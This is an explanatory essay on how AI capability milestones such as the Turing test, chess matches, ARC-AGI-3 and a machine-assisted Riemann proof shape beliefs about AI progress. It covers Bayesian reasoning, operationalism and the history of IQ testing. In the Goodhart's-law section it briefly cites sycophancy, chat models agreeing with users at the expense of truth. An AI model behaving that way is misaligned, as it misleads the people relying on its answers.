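# How long-lived capability milestones shape perceptions of AI progress

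## What a capability milestone is and how far a pass should change a belief

A capability milestone is a publicly known task or score that counts as a sign of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) when a machine achieves it. Beating the world chess champion was one. Another, which held that status for longer, was holding a typed conversation so well that a judge cannot tell the machine from a person. A handful of such tasks have stood for the progress of the whole field for decades, and they are known to people who will never read a technical paper on AI. What a pass shows about a machine can differ greatly from what people take it to show, and most arguments about milestones are about that difference.

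Researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare AI systems. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that the scoring rule takes the judge's opinion out of the result, whereas the outcome of a conversation test depends heavily on who is judging. Some milestones are benchmark scores, while others, such as a chess match or the proof of a famous theorem, happen once. Most benchmarks never become milestones. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, guided years of computer vision research, and around 2015 a program beat the estimated human score on it, yet few people outside the field know what it is.

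Chess did better with the public than the Turing test, for reasons that have little to do with which is the sounder test. Anybody can understand a machine beating a champion. The result needs no scale because the machine is compared with people, and a reader who has lost at chess already knows roughly how hard the game is. The match also ended on a particular day, when the champion resigned the last game. The Turing test, a 1950 conversation test also called the imitation game, is just as easy to explain, and *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) lists the BBC, CNN, *The Economist* and *Wired* among the outlets that brought it to the general public. But no single day marks a pass. Many builders have claimed one, and according to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), practical contests emerged only from the early 1990s. The test has lasted anyway, which suggests that being easy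 to explain matters more than having a clear end.

The same events turn up whenever somebody sketches the history of the field. Even *Integrated Sensing and Edge AI* (2025), an engineering paper on mobile networks, has a paragraph on Turing, Deep Blue and AlphaGo. The line up to 2025 runs:

- 1950: Alan Turing, a British mathematician, described the imitation game.
- 1997: Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer, beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion.
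- 2016: AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go.
- 2023: GPT-4, a language model from the company OpenAI, scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers.
- 2025: Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal.

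On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, had until then been the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same day, the evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

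### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) gets more attention than any of these milestones, and there is no agreed way to score it. People roughly agree that AGI is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, but their definitions differ beyond that.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and can take over almost any operation that needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Later definitions were economic. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and a press report that a later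 contract set the threshold at the ability to earn about $100 billion in profits.

Another approach is to adapt tests that psychologists wrote for people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) does this, and sets the bar at the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Burnell and colleagues prefer a profile of abilities to a single total. They propose testing a system on ten mental faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, and giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then calculate the share of those adults the system beats on each faculty.

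AGI could arrive years earlier under one definition than under another. For example, a system might do most paid work while its memory stays below the median adult's. Forecasts have the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds several definitions in use, including one based on doing most human professions as well as a typical person and another based on the effect on the whole economy. People using different definitions can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

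### The arithmetic of a pass

Suppose a machine passes a famous test, and somebody wants to know whether it also has a wider ability, say the ability to do most office work. How impressive the pass looks is not much help. The right tool is Bayes' rule, the standard formula in probability for revising a belief on new evidence. In its simplest form:

odds after the pass = odds before the pass × likelihood ratio

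The likelihood ratio is the chance that a machine with the wider ability would pass, divided by the chance that a machine without it would pass. A belief of 10% before the test is odds of 1 to 9. If the ratio is 9, a pass raises the odds to 9 to 9, or 50%. If the ratio is 1.2, a pass raises the odds to only 1.2 to 9, or about 12%.

Imagine 1,000 machines, of which 100 have the ability. On the stricter test, 90 of those 100 pass, and so do 90 of the 900 that lack the ability, so half of the machines that pass have it. Now suppose that 675 of the 900 can pass in some other way. There are then 765 passers, and the same 90 able machines make up a little under 12% of them. The share fell only because more machines without the ability passed.

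This is why much of the dispute over AI tests is about how a machine could pass without the capability being tested. Nguyen describes two ways. The training data may already contain the test's questions, or the machine may learn a shortcut instead of the concept. Some image classifiers, for example, recognised cows far more readily on grass than on a beach. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises a broader argument that the AI researcher François Chollet made in 2019, that a benchmark measures skill and enough training data can produce skill without any general capacity to reason.

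If the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, a pass should not change the belief. For example, *How trust networks shape students' opinions* (2025) models students who use Bayes' rule to judge an AI tool from their own grades. A student who did the work without the tool learns nothing about it from the grade, because the grade would have been the same however good the tool was.

Surprise is a poor guide to how far a pass should change a belief. If a feat has a 1% chance of happening whether or not the machine has the wider ability, it should leave a 10% belief in that ability at 10%, however much it astonishes people. It may still rightly change their view of how fast AI is moving. The effect of a second pass depends on how much the tests overlap. If a machine with the ability is nine times as likely to pass each of two unrelated tests as a machine without it, passing both should take the belief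 from 10% to 50% and then to 90%. If the tests are so alike that any machine that passes one will pass the other, the second pass should leave the belief at 50%. One model's scores on a batch of similar exams probably overlap a good deal in this way.

Failing an easy test can change a belief more than passing it does. Of the 235 machines that fail the easier test above, 10 have the ability, so a failure lowers the belief from 10% to about 4%, a bigger change than a pass makes.

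Two reasonable people can accept the Riemann result and still draw very different conclusions from it. There is no doubt that the machine passed. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified it a day after its release. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports separate checks that finished with no errors. What the proof shows about anything outside mathematics is much less clear. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, sets out two readings. One is that the proof is a warning sign that people had named beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran advocate of AI safety, called the hypothesis the "coal mine canary for dangerously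 advanced AI". The other is that the kind of intelligence that proved it does not reach far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so a model could do this and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Yudkowsky's reading requires a high likelihood ratio, and the wedding reading requires one near 1. Two people who both start at 10% could therefore accept the whole proof and end at 50% and 12%. Evidence about how well machines that do first-rate mathematics perform at other work might bring them closer to agreement, but further study of the proof would not. The gap also depends on the ability in question. It would be smaller for the claim that AI can do research mathematics, because producing the proof comes very close to demonstrating that ability.

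Nobody knows these ratios exactly, and test designers have often done little to help. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of the ability being tested or no definition at all, and a little under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured that ability.

### Distortion

A milestone has a distorting effect when people change a belief or decision more or less than the pass warrants, or when they work on passing the test instead of developing the ability it is meant to measure. Someone who moves from 10% to 50% after a pass with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 has overreacted, and someone who stays at 10% after one with a ratio of 9 has underreacted. Burnell and colleagues think people often underestimate or overhype today's AI tools because there is no agreed measure.

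A small change in belief can justify a large change in a decision. If a precaution has little downside and the harm it prevents is enormous, a rise in belief from 10% to 12% may be reason enough to take it. The pass distorts a decision only when the properly revised belief would not support what people decide.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Work that goes only into the test raises the pass rate of machines that lack the ability, so the score rises while the ratio in the arithmetic above falls from 9 towards 1.2. Nguyen's example is sycophancy, chat models' habit of agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. But Nguyen also notes that turning performance into a target lets researchers compare methods, keep what works and often reach the goal, so work on a well-chosen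 test can build the ability as well.

The ratio can only be estimated, so any claim that a milestone distorted people's beliefs is also an estimate. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard observes that when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, it "barely made the news". That was too little coverage if the test still separates thinking machines from the rest, but about right if a machine could pass by 2025 without much wider ability.

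### From milestone to perception

Most people learn about a test secondhand, most obviously through the press, which tends to raise larger questions when it reports a result. Three days after the Riemann proof, Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) told readers that some wondered whether this was the beginning of superintelligence. People also learn about tests through forecasts. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem, one of a short list of prize problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of 2026. A miss like that gives people reason to reconsider all their other forecasts.

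Contracts can make money depend on whether a milestone has been reached. Under Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, its rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI had arrived, and Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration that it had. Six months later, Microsoft announced new terms under which payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

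Safety rules similarly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stated precautions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published policies of this sort. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

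Writers on milestones hold four main views, each of which can be put as a claim about the likelihood ratio or about how people handle it. Some argue that a test fixed in advance is the best yardstick, because it commits everybody to a ratio before they know the result. Critics who draw on the history of mental testing answer that a score is not the ability it stands for, and that the ratio is usually lower than it looks. Others, with computer chess as their main case, argue that milestones last because they are convenient to stage, score and report. If so, their fame is no evidence about the ratio. A fourth group complains that people raise the bar after every pass, lowering the ratio once they have seen who won. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was already making this complaint in the 1970s, according to Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025).

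## The case for fixing a test in advance, from Bridgman to Turing

People who favour fixing a test in advance want to end arguments that are only about the word "intelligent". If both sides first agree on a procedure, and agree to call a machine intelligent if it passes, they only have to run the test. This gives "intelligent" an operational definition, which defines a concept by the procedure for measuring it. Operationalism, which came from physics, is the stronger doctrine that a scientific concept means no more than the operations that measure it.

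### Operationalism

Percy Bridgman, the Harvard physicist who set out operationalism, had practical reasons to worry about measurement. Hasok Chang's *Operationalism* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how Bridgman's laboratory reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had produced before. No existing gauge worked at those pressures, so he had to devise new ones before he could say what pressure he had reached. He also had in mind Einstein's work on simultaneity. Earlier physicists assumed that two distant events either happen at the same moment or do not. Einstein asked how an observer would find out, and showed that the answer depends on how the observer is moving. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman argued that physicists could have been ready for this without any new experiment if they had asked earlier what they did when they called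 two events simultaneous.

Bridgman's main example is length. To measure a house lot, a surveyor lays a rod along it end over end and counts. For Bridgman, the concept of length is just that procedure, together with the precautions a physicist would take about temperature and magnetism. A moving street car needs a different procedure, and he asks how the observer should board it with the measuring stick. Over a large area of land, the surveyor instead measures angles between beams of light and calculates the distances. Physicists find the spacing of atoms in a crystal by putting X-ray readings into an equation from the wave theory of light.

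Bridgman concluded, importantly for AI tests, that two sets of operations define two concepts, which strictly should have two names. Physicists use the single word "length" because measuring with a rod and measuring with light beams give the same number wherever both can be used. He accepted this as a convenience, but warned that finer measurement might one day show that the two numbers differ.

Psychology had reached a similar position four years earlier. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring observed that people's scores on a mental test differ widely, hardly change when they repeat it, and put them in roughly the same order as a second test does. He concluded that "Intelligence is what the tests test." Boring himself called this definition narrow and offered it as a starting point until observation allowed psychologists to extend it, though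 the line is famous as an example of crude thinking. To extend it, he suggested treating an ability that has a 60% correlation with the test as 60% intelligence and 40% special skill. (A modern statistician would usually square the correlation and say 36%.) He also mentioned competent army surgeons who scored low, and saw no contradiction with his definition, because the tests measured one factor among many.

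Boring's student Stanley Smith Stevens turned this modest proposal into a programme. In 1935 he proposed testing the meaning of every concept in psychology against "the concrete operations by which the concept is determined", and announced this as a revolution that would make further revolutions impossible. The psychologist Edward Tolman worked this way in the laboratory, measuring his rats' hunger as the time since their last feeding, though he never denied that hunger is also a feeling.

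Bridgman disliked what the psychologists had made of his idea. According to Chang, he wrote privately in 1936 that he had washed his hands of Stevens, and in 1953 he said that he had created a Frankenstein. The psychologists valued operations because anyone can watch them, but Bridgman thought that checking an operation was a private act that each scientist has to do alone. Public tests of AI fit the psychologists' view, since a test can settle an argument between strangers only if both can see the result.

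### Turing's 1950 paper

Turing (1950) opens *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" and within a paragraph replaces it with a question about a game. He argues that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words, an opinion poll could settle it, which is absurd.

In Turing's game, a man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator sits in another, and they communicate in typed messages. The interrogator tries to work out which is the man, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing's new question is whether the interrogator will be wrong as often with the machine as with the man, so the pass mark depends on how often men succeed. If men fool 40% of interrogators, the machine has to fool about 40% too. Later in the paper, a man replaces the woman, and most readers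 now think the machine's task is to pass as a human of either sex.

The players type their answers, which hides their looks and voices, and the interrogator may ask about anything. Turing's sample questions cover poetry, chess and arithmetic. When asked to add 34957 and 70764, the player pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not mention the error, but a machine that added instantly and perfectly would be easy to identify. He allows only digital computers to play the machine's part. Given enough storage and speed, one such computer can mimic any other machine that moves between separate, definite states, so the question is whether a suitable program is possible.

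He then made two forecasts. The first was that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He measured storage in binary digits, so this is 125 megabytes, about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer of the day. Organisers of later contests took the remaining 30% chance of a wrong identification as the pass mark, although Turing offered it only as a prediction of how far machines would have got. An interrogator guessing at random would be right half the time, so a machine identified correctly 70% of the time can still be distinguished from a person.

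The other forecast was that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Researchers can check the prediction about interrogators by having people question a machine by keyboard, but the obvious way to check the forecast about educated opinion is the kind of poll Turing had just called absurd.

### Definition, evidence or thought experiment

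Philosophers still disagree about what Turing was proposing, and the answer affects how much a machine's passing his test should change our beliefs. The best-known reading is that he gave an operational definition of thinking. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy read him that way in 1956. They liked that the definition was operational but immediately saw a problem. A machine could pass by looking up its replies in a table of every possible conversation of a given length, and nobody would want to say that it was thinking.

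Jack Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, rejects this reading on textual grounds. Turing spoke of a criterion, and in a 1952 radio discussion he said he did not want to give a definition of thinking. He also allowed that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what a man does. Such a machine would lose the game, so losing cannot prove that a machine does not think. Success is therefore at most a sufficient condition for thinking, just as breathing unaided is sufficient but not necessary for being alive.

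The table of conversations also loses most of its force as an objection on Copeland's reading, because a criterion only has to hold in the actual world, while a definition has to hold in every imaginable one. An interrogator who types 500 characters, using 26 letters and a space, can produce about 10⁷¹⁵ different strings. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, so nobody will ever build the table. Experiments would still have to show whether a program that doesn't think can get through five minutes of questioning with simpler tricks, such as changing the subject and making jokes.

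James Moor, an American philosopher, proposed a weaker reading of Turing's test, in which passing a rigorous game is good evidence of intelligence, but later poor games can overturn the inference. The strength of that evidence is a likelihood ratio, though Moor's reading doesn't specify its size. People treat most tests this way.

Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, argues that both Moor and the operationalists miss Turing's motive. She relies on his 1948 report, which describes an earlier version of the game. A poor chess player plays either another poor player or a "paper machine", a program that a human operator carries out by hand, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing said he had tried something like this. Just before describing the game, he wrote that whether we regard a thing as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind as on the thing, and the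 report calls intelligence an "emotional concept". If he meant that seriously, the interrogator's reaction partly determines whether the machine is intelligent. Moor's reading then fails, because there is no separate fact inside the machine for a pass to be evidence of. But the 1950 paper does not repeat the phrase "emotional concept", and Proudfoot's interpretation depends on Turing still holding the 1948 view.

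Turing may not have intended the game as a practical protocol. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four versions of it in the paper, with different pairs of players: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, machine and man. He argues that physicists vary conditions one by one in this way when they run an experiment in their heads. Turing never gave the number of interrogators, and when he raised the question of why not to try the experiment straight away, he answered that he was asking about imaginable computers. Gonçalves also cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing called it gross cheating to arrange a machine's experiences so that it builds itself up into a form intended from the start. A valid player therefore could not be coached for the game, and Gonçalves concludes that nobody has ever held a practical Turing test.

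But Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecasts would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment. He seems to have wanted somebody to run it once machines could learn well enough for it to be interesting. Copeland has the stronger argument about definition, and Gonçalves is right that the paper leaves much of the procedure open. Contest organisers had to supply the missing rules and chose different ones, so the milestone known as the Turing test is a family of procedures.

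### What a fixed test is good for

The case for Turing's approach does not depend on what he intended. Without an agreed procedure, even people with large sums at stake have trouble saying whether something has happened, which is why a panel was to rule on AGI for Microsoft and OpenAI. A bet needs terms that both sides accept before either knows the result, and a test with a scoring rule supplies them. It also commits doubters, because someone who agrees beforehand that a pass would be strong evidence can't later call it weak without everybody noticing.

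The best recent example of a test exposing a failed prediction is ARC-AGI-3, whose own designers had made the prediction. ARC Prize, the organisation behind François Chollet's series of benchmarks, released it in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules, the goal and how to reach it by trying things. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not chosen for skill at puzzles, and found that people could solve every game. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with a human baseline, which for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. In March the leading models scored under 1%.

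ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that before the launch its staff expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI. They thought that even an AI that solved a game would need far more exploration than a person. Six months later GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. If the prediction had been that machines would continue to lack "real understanding", its supporters could have defended it indefinitely.

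ARC Prize keeps some sets of tasks hidden to stop them getting into training data. For the earlier rounds, only scores on the hidden sets count as state of the art, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The organisers also check that the tasks are fair to people. Each task in ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, was tried by two to ten members of the public and solved by at least two of them.

### One test, two scores

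Bridgman's rule about names causes trouble even for a test as careful as ARC-AGI-3. To play a game, a language model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the screen, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3's standard harness is the same for every company's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes down.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported what happened when its engineers changed how the model was run. Under the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew long, it also lost sight of its oldest moves. The engineers let it keep its reasoning and had long records summarised instead of cut off. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a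 sixth as much output.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on hidden games with two harnesses. It scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing memory. At the low thinking setting, its score on the standard harness dropped to 17.5%, while on the OpenAI-adapted harness it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. The gap is not limited to OpenAI's models. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has a self-reported score of 99.95% with Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, against an official score of 30.16% for that model.

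By Bridgman's standard, these two procedures measure different concepts. One measures how well a model plays when it must choose what to write down, and the other measures how well it plays with the memory its makers designed for it. He allowed one name for two procedures only where they give the same number, and here the same model's scores on the same games differ by 37 points. ARC Prize does nearly what he asked by labeling each result on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* by harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says near the top that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", using the benchmark's name without a harness label.

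A strict believer in fixing tests in advance has to choose the number from the standard harness, because those were the rules in March. ARC Prize adds that a future AGI ought to be able to solve the games under those conditions. But OpenAI reasonably objects that its customers use the models with memory switched on, and that a person who forgot their own reasoning after each move would also play badly. Announcing a rule early stops people from bending it to suit the result, but it doesn't ensure that the rule is sensible. Both numbers should be reported, and anyone betting on the test should say which one they mean.

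Bridgman's rule becomes unworkable if applied strictly. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that it would split science into endless concepts of length and temperature, when the aim is to connect things. ARC Prize's table for GPT-6 Astra has six settings for reasoning effort and two harnesses, so a strict operationalist would count twelve abilities. A more usable version of the rule would allow one name when the numbers roughly agree and require separate names when they differ as much as Astra's do.

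### Reading more into a score

A deeper objection is that hardly anybody cares about the operation. People follow ARC-AGI-3 to learn about intelligence, not about how machines do at small puzzle games, and they will take the score as an answer regardless of the definition.

Boring had already seen this happen. Army psychologists had found that the average "mental age" of Americans was about fourteen, where weaker studies before the war had suggested sixteen. The public was alarmed to hear that Americans were a nation of fourteen-year-olds. Boring replied that by the same reasoning they were a nation of twenty-year-olds in height, and that the figure only marked the age at which scores stop rising. He wished psychologists had chosen a more technical word than "intelligence" but thought it was too late to change it. Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, blamed the numbers for making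 a test look like a foot rule.

The same thing happened to ARC-AGI-3, although its makers had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI and repeated this when GPT-6 Astra came close to one. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* still described OpenAI as having declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score.

Strict operationalism cannot tell us whether a test of intelligence is a good one. If the procedure defines the concept, the procedure is automatically valid, as the philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out, and the question makes no sense. This ends the dispute only by ruling out the question most people wanted answered. Bridgman himself conceded in 1938 that equating meanings with operations went too far when taken out of context.

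Operationalists have a more moderate reply, which has the advantage of describing what working scientists did. Uljana Feest, a philosopher of science whom Chang discusses at length, argues that psychologists who gave operational definitions were "partially and temporarily" specifying how they used a word. For example, they would state which observations counted as signs of hunger in an experiment, and they expected to revise this. Boring's provisional definition fits this description.

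Chang illustrates such revision with the potter Josiah Wedgwood, who wanted to measure the heat of his kilns in the 18th century. Mercury boils away and glass melts at those temperatures, so he used the shrinkage of clay, which he assumed was proportional to temperature. Converted to Fahrenheit, his scale put his air furnace at 21,877 degrees. Nobody had a better thermometer to check it against. But the chemist John Daniell pointed out that silver melts very soon after it reaches a bright red heat, as anyone who used silver crucibles knew, and Wedgwood's scale put its melting point far above that. People's rough knowledge of high temperatures, from fires and crucibles, was enough to show that a definite procedure was giving absurd numbers.

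A milestone can work in the same way. The procedure stays fixed while a bet is running. Once the result is in, anyone may compare it with what else they know about the machine and propose a better test for next time, as long as the old result stays on the record. I find this the most defensible form of the view, but it gives up a good deal.

 A pass settles the bet and leaves the argument about intelligence open.

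### Tests proposed in advance

Recent proposals for tests of this kind are meant for AGI specifically. Ng (2026), a machine-learning researcher and teacher, proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" for judging claims to have built it. His reason is that the public takes AGI to mean computers as intelligent as people, able to do most or all knowledge work.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (February 2026) reports that he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive by itself at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis says a system that could do this would be AGI.

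The test is attractive because the answer cannot be in the training data, provided the organisers keep later text out. A machine without much ability to do original physics would have very little chance of passing, so a pass would be strong evidence of that ability. Failure would show almost nothing, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. Like the imitation game on Copeland's reading, the test could at best be a sufficient condition. Passing may not be sufficient for AGI, because a machine could find the equations of gravity and still be poor at much else. In the same report, Hassabis complains that current systems lack consistent ability across domains.

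The procedure also leaves many details unspecified. Einstein published a paper in 1911 predicting that gravity bends starlight, so it matters whether "up to 1911" includes that year. The wording of the question matters too, because asking for a theory of gravity that fits with special relativity would give away part of the solution. The organisers would have to decide how many attempts to allow and how close to Einstein's equations an answer must be. The system would also have to be trained specially for the test, on the comparatively small amount of text that survives from before the cut-off. If it failed, defenders of today's models could fairly reply that those models had not been tested.

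## The case that a test score is not the ability, from the history of mental testing

Ng and Hassabis both assume that a machine able to pass one demanding test would have a much wider ability. Psychologists made the same assumption about people early in the twentieth century. Within about twenty years, Americans were treating a short test for sorting pupils in Paris as a measure of a fixed quantity inside every person. The embarrassment that followed helped push psychologists to work out when a score can stand for an ability, and critics of AI benchmarks have borrowed many of their arguments from that work.

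### From a school test to IQ

In 1904 the French minister of public instruction appointed the psychologist Alfred Binet to a commission on pupils who could not keep up in Paris schools. The commission wanted special classes, so it needed a way to pick the children for them, as Minton (1998) explains in an introduction to the paper that came out of this work. Earlier testers had measured how sharp people's senses were because they thought intelligence depended on them. By 1901 the American psychologist James McKeen Cattell and his students had found that these measures were unrelated to students' grades, and most psychologists gave up on them.

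Binet and the physician Théodore Simon tested comprehension and judgment instead. They tried tasks on children whom schools, hospitals and asylums already considered normal or "retarded", the term of the time, and kept thirty that separated the two groups. These ranged in difficulty from following a lighted match with the eyes to explaining the difference between abstract words such as boredom and weariness.

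*New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (Binet, 1905) limited the examiner to establishing the child's present state, with no prognosis and no opinion on whether the backwardness was inborn. Binet also warned that the scale did not, strictly speaking, measure intelligence. Bridgman's surveyor can lay a rod end over end because lengths add up, but Binet saw no way to lay one intellectual quality on top of another, so the scale could only rank children. He added that "for the necessities of practice this classification is equivalent to a measure", and later testers remembered this concession better than the warning.

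Binet continued to object to the idea that a child's intelligence is fixed. The Hechinger Report quotes his 1909 complaint that teachers lose interest in pupils they think unintelligent, and a Macmillan psychology textbook quotes another line from that year: "We must protest and act against this brutal pessimism."

Two small changes made the ranking look like a quantity. In 1908 Binet and Simon rearranged their tasks by age, putting a task at the six-year level if at least 75% of six-year-olds passed it. A child who did as well as the average eight-year-old had a "mental level" of eight. According to Minton, American translators wrote "mental age", which implied an orderly development that Binet had not intended. Then in 1912 the German psychologist William Stern divided mental age by actual age, because being a year behind is more serious at five (4/5, or 0.80) than at twelve (11/12, or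 0.92). But expressing the gap as a ratio made something a child might close look like a property of the child. Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford, multiplied Stern's ratio by 100 for his 1916 American edition of the scale, which gave IQ its familiar form.

Henry Goddard, who ran research at the Vineland Training School in New Jersey, did the most to bring the scale to the United States. In his introduction to *The Development of Intelligence in Children* (1916), the English translation of Binet and Simon's work, he recalls learning of the tests in 1908 and using them on the school's pupils. Goddard thought intelligence was a single inherited quantity. Terman largely agreed, and expected scores to guide what schooling and work a child should have, the sort of forecast Binet had refused to make.

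### The Army tests and Brigham's retraction

When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, a committee under the psychologist Robert Yerkes, with Goddard and Terman among its members, wrote tests that one examiner could give to a whole room. About 1.7 million recruits took them. Men who could read English took a written test called Alpha, and the rest took a picture test called Beta. One Alpha question asked whether Crisco was a patent medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food, which gave an advantage to recruits who had grown up near an American grocery.

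The journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the tests in a series of articles in *The New Republic* in 1922. He accepted that they might sort men usefully for a particular job, such as officer training, but he objected to the further claim that they measured intelligence, since the testers had no independent way to check this. He pointed out that the share of men who got an A depended on time limits the testers had chosen. He wrote that if people came to treat the tests as a final judgment on a child, it would be better to have the tests "sunk without warning in the Sargasso Sea". Terman mostly ridiculed Lippmann in reply, putting him in the company of people who rejected evolution or believed the earth was flat, and said little about how anyone knew what the tests measured.

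The work of Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist, shows how much harm can come from treating a test score as the ability itself. In his 1923 book *A Study of American Intelligence*, he reanalysed the Army test data and found that immigrants who had lived in the United States for more than twenty years scored about as well as men born there, while recent arrivals scored much lower. The obvious explanation is that the earlier immigrants had had time to learn English and American habits. Brigham concluded instead that each wave of immigrants had been less intelligent than the one before, and he tied this to a theory of "Nordic" superiority. Congress sharply restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe the next year, though historians disagree about how much the Army scores influenced that decision.

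Brigham withdrew his conclusions in 1930, calling his study "without foundation". One reason was that the parts of the Alpha test did not all measure the same thing, so adding them into one score made no sense. The other was that a test in English could compare only people who had had an equal chance to learn the language. He was not opposed to testing, and had led the work on the first SAT, the American college entrance test, four years earlier.

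### What correlations between tests show

Brigham's first reason concerned a theory that most testers relied on. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He attributed this to a single general factor, which he called *g*. In his theory, a test score depends partly on *g* and partly on something specific to that test. If one test correlates at 0.8 with *g* and another at 0.7, the two tests should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. In the same way, the theory predicts the correlation between every pair of tests in a battery, and Spearman's data fitted it fairly well.

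Another English psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed in 1916 that the same correlations can appear without any general factor. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent abilities, and one test draws on a random 64 of them and another on a random 49. The tests will share about 31 abilities, and the correlation between them will again be 0.56. A psychologist therefore cannot tell from the scores alone whether they reflect Spearman's general factor or Thomson's many independent abilities.

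*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* distinguishes psychometric *g*, a summary of the correlations between test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity inside the person that causes them. Psychometric *g* is about as well established as anything in psychology. It usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in a battery of tests, and versions of it from different batteries correlate with one another above 0.95. Psychologists still dispute what causes the correlations. Some think that separate abilities help each other grow during childhood, which would also make the scores correlate.

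A school that knows a pupil's score in one subject can make a decent guess at the others, whatever the reason the scores correlate. The reason matters a great deal when somebody works on one score directly. Drilling a child in vocabulary lists will raise the vocabulary score, but there is no reason to expect better geometry unless the drill has also improved a general capacity.

### Construct validity

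Boring's definition of intelligence as what the tests test left no room to ask whether a test measures what its name suggests. In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association gave psychologists a term for this question, construct validity, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) developed the idea. A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of it.

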